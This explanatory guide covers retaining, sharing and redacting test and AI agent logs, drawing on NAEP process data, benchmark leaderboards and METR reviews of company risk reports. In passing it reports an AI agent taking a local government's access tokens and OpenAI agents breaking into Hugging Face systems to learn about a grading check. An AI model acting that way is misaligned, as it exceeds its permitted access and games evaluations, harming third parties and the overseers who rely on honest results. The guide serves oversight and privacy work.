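| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log, grades, and versions of the task, scaffold and grader | As long as anyone relies on the score | Somebody may need to recompute it |
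| List linking pupils' names to their code numbers | Until the period for appeals and corrections ends | After that, it mainly adds risk |
| Screen recordings and mouse positions | Until the checks that use them are finished | They are large and reveal a lot |
| Environment snapshots | Start and end of every attempt; others only for disputed attempts | They take up the most space |
| Working passwords and access keys | Not at all | Anyone who reads the log could use them |

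If a log needs special software, the assessor should also keep that software or a plain-text copy of the log.

### What to store with the log

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US agency that runs NAEP, asked the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS) how to share its logs. NISS convened expert panels, and one of them, in NISS's *Release of Process Data to Researchers* (2020), recommended giving researchers a data dictionary and telling them when and why a variable's name had changed and how to connect the old data with the new.

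A log that strangers can use needs at least:

- the data dictionary
- the versions of the test, the logging code and the grader, with a history of changes
- pictures of the screens, because switching pages means something different if a reading passage and its question don't fit on one screen
- a list of known faults, with the versions and dates they affect
- a checksum for each file

A fault list saves every new analyst from rediscovering the same problem. PIAAC, for example, could have noted in one line that the recorded pause after a typed number is always zero.

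A *checksum* is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the code. If an assessor publishes a log's checksum right after the test, an auditor can recompute it years later to confirm that the log is the same file. A matching checksum doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with.

### Recognizing pupils without their names

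People can still identify pupils in a log that uses code numbers instead of names. The 2020 panel recommended giving researchers a file with each pupil's school code, demographic details, disability information, English-learner status and total points. Researchers need these details to compare groups, but few pupils share the same combination. Suppose 25 pupils at a school took the test, and only one of the three English learners among them had extra time. Anyone who knows the class can find that pupil's row and read the score.

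Detailed records of behavior can also identify pupils. Sorting the time spent on each question in a 15-question block into four broad categories gives 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns, while the largest NAEP file has about 30,000 pupils. Real times cluster, so far fewer patterns occur, but most pupils would probably still have a unique one. A unique pattern identifies a pupil only if somebody has another record to match it with, such as a screen recording from the same session. Rounding the times therefore protects pupils much less than controlling who gets the file.

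Typed text is a greater problem. NCES does not disclose writing samples, but the first panel in NISS's *Making NCES Process Data Available* warned that researchers could rebuild pupils' essays from raw text logs. One compromise would be to record when each key was pressed and whether it was a letter, a space or a deletion, but not which letter. This would show pauses and bursts of rewriting, but not what the pupil had changed.

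Logs can also expose questions that a testing program wants to use again. If nearly every pupil with full marks finished by typing "3/4", anyone reading the logs can learn the answer without seeing the question. The first panel wanted NCES to assess this risk formally before sharing anything about unreleased questions.

#### The four tiers and what NCES offers

The panel proposed using the four levels of access that NCES already had for other data.

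| Tier | Who has access | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Published summaries |
| 2. Protected | Users of NCES's online analysis tool | Demographic and summary variables, through the tool |
| 3. Restricted | Researchers with an NCES license | Files on individual pupils, plus raw logs for released items without the pupils' text |
| 4. Highly restricted | Researchers at a federal data center | The missing text and, if NCES agrees, more about unreleased items |

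The arrangement NCES describes on its website corresponds to the third tier. Licensed researchers can apply for logs from the 2017 mathematics tests. The grade 8 release came out in 2021 and covers a block of 15 items taken by about 28,200 pupils. The grade 4 release, scheduled for 2023, covers 29 items from two blocks, each taken by about 30,000 pupils. Each row contains the pupil's code number, the block, the item and its type, the action, the elapsed time and any further details.

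NCES warns that the files may contain identifying information despite its precautions. Re-identifying a pupil or school is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. These penalties should deter licensed researchers, but they won't undo the harm if a file leaks.

The grade 8 release includes ready-made variables, but NCES left them out of the grade 4 release so that researchers would get to know the data and build their own. The 2020 panel had argued for providing them because they save duplicated work and ensure everyone defines a measure the same way. The panel's argument seems stronger, but publishing the code for a few standard variables with the raw logs would serve both aims.

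### What an agent's log can give away

A successful trajectory usually contains the answer to the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that were looking for hidden strings and found them in online blogs. Future agents could find published logs in the same way, and developers could accidentally train models on them. An evaluator can limit both risks by publishing logs only for tasks it has retired, much as NAEP does with its items.

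Tool output can include working credentials. When Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map, those tokens probably ended up in its transcript. Whoever shares a transcript has to remove any tokens from the shared copy, and the tokens' owner has to cancel them, because somebody may have read the original.

Agents also read a lot about people who have nothing to do with the test. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents, 79.2% of the tracked private items reached the agent through tool results when no safeguards were in place. Agents disclosed such an item in their final action in 46.8% of tasks. A log can therefore contain a lot of other people's data even when the agent discloses none of it.

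Removing this data automatically is difficult. The benchmark's analysis software recognized only 70.5% to 73.1% of the private items that agents had read. A redaction program with the same success rate would leave more than a quarter of those items in the log.

Companies may also worry about trade secrets. *RedAct* (2026) lists what a competitor could reuse from a trajectory: formulas, thresholds, tool choices, the order of steps, and routines for checking results. It compares publishing the raw trajectory, publishing only the answer, and publishing a version that keeps the evidence for an audit but describes the protected parts in general terms.

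For the refund agent, "refunds above $85 go to a supervisor" might become "applies the company's limit". That wording protects the number but could hide a mistake, because a reader can't tell whether an $80 refund was below the limit. Adding "below the limit" to the refund event would solve this without revealing the number.

### Public release, gated access and summaries

| Method | What outsiders can do | Main weakness | Example |
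|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Ask their own questions | Nobody can take the data back | SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench |
| Gated access | Ask the questions that the owner's terms allow | Everybody else has to trust the people admitted | NAEP's licensed files |
| Summary | Check whether the published figures are consistent | The owner chooses what to include | The public version of a company's risk report |

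According to Kirgis and colleagues, the three leaderboards in the first row have begun to publish logs with their results. Publishing SWE-Bench logs is probably less likely to leak answers than publishing logs from a private hacking test, because many of the fixes are already in the software projects' public histories. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to be released by default for new models and benchmarks, with restricted access where necessary. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults, so that findings like Liu's about TAU-bench don't stay scattered across papers and blog posts.

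An investigation at OpenAI, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how gated access can work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, working for METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment and agreed in advance to answer seven questions. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

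The investigators concluded that the agents had broken in to gather information about a grading check, which OpenAI never ran. A list of network requests could have revealed the intrusion but probably not its purpose. But even if all three investigators worked all six days, each had to cover about 72 transcripts a day, so they can't have read every long one closely. Readers also have no way to ask questions beyond the seven already asked.

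### When redaction changes the conclusion

Anthropic published a shortened version of its August 2026 risk report and gave METR a fuller one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

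Readers of the review know which way to adjust their opinion, but they can't judge the examples themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't see the evidence directly either, since they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report described the effect as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, after seeing the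 private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a related assessment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The agreement allowed METR to say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

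Every redacted log or report should state whether anything important to its conclusions was removed, even if nothing was, so that readers don't have to guess. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company removed anything important to the conclusions apart from what the text points out.

### Redacting a log without breaking it

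Suppose the hotel company wants to share a log of its refund agent serving real customers. One customer has two bookings, and only H-5120 is eligible for a refund. The table shows part of the invented log before and after redaction.

| Event | Type | Caused by | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Tool call, find_bookings | Model call 5 | maria.lopez@example.com | [EMAIL 1] |
| 15 | Tool result | Event 14 | Maria Lopez; H-4471, fixed rate; H-5120, flexible rate | [CUSTOMER 1]; [BOOKING 1], fixed rate; [BOOKING 2], flexible rate |
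| 16 | Customer message | | "I'm in hospital with pneumonia. Please refund H-4471." | "[HEALTH DETAIL]. Please refund [BOOKING 1]." |
| 17 | Tool call, issue_refund | Model call 6 | H-4471, $240 | [BOOKING 1], $240 |

An analyst can still see that the customer gave a health reason and that the agent then tried to refund the wrong booking. If the company had replaced every sensitive value with "[REDACTED]", nobody could match event 17 to a booking.

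The procedure has six steps:

1. Make a copy to redact, and keep the original unchanged under restricted access.
2. Keep each event's number, type and links. If a whole event has to go, leave an empty entry with its number and type.
3. Replace each sensitive value with a label for its kind, and use the same label wherever the value recurs in that attempt.
4. Keep the facts that the evidence rules need, such as the booking's rate. If exact dates could identify someone, shift all the dates in the attempt by the same amount, so that the 48-hour rule still gives the same answer.
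5. Run the evidence rules on both versions, as when testing a format conversion.
6. Publish the number of replacements of each kind and any results that changed.

The labels should be arbitrary. If a program computed them from the email addresses by a known formula, anyone who suspected that Maria Lopez was in the log could run the formula on her address and look for a match. Using new labels for each attempt is also safer, unless the analysis has to follow a customer from one conversation to the next.

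Software can find card numbers and email addresses by their format, but a sentence about an illness has no fixed format, so people should read a sample of the redacted messages. If an evidence rule gives a different result in step 5, the redaction has removed evidence. The company then has to restore some of the detail or let an independent reviewer check that result against the original.
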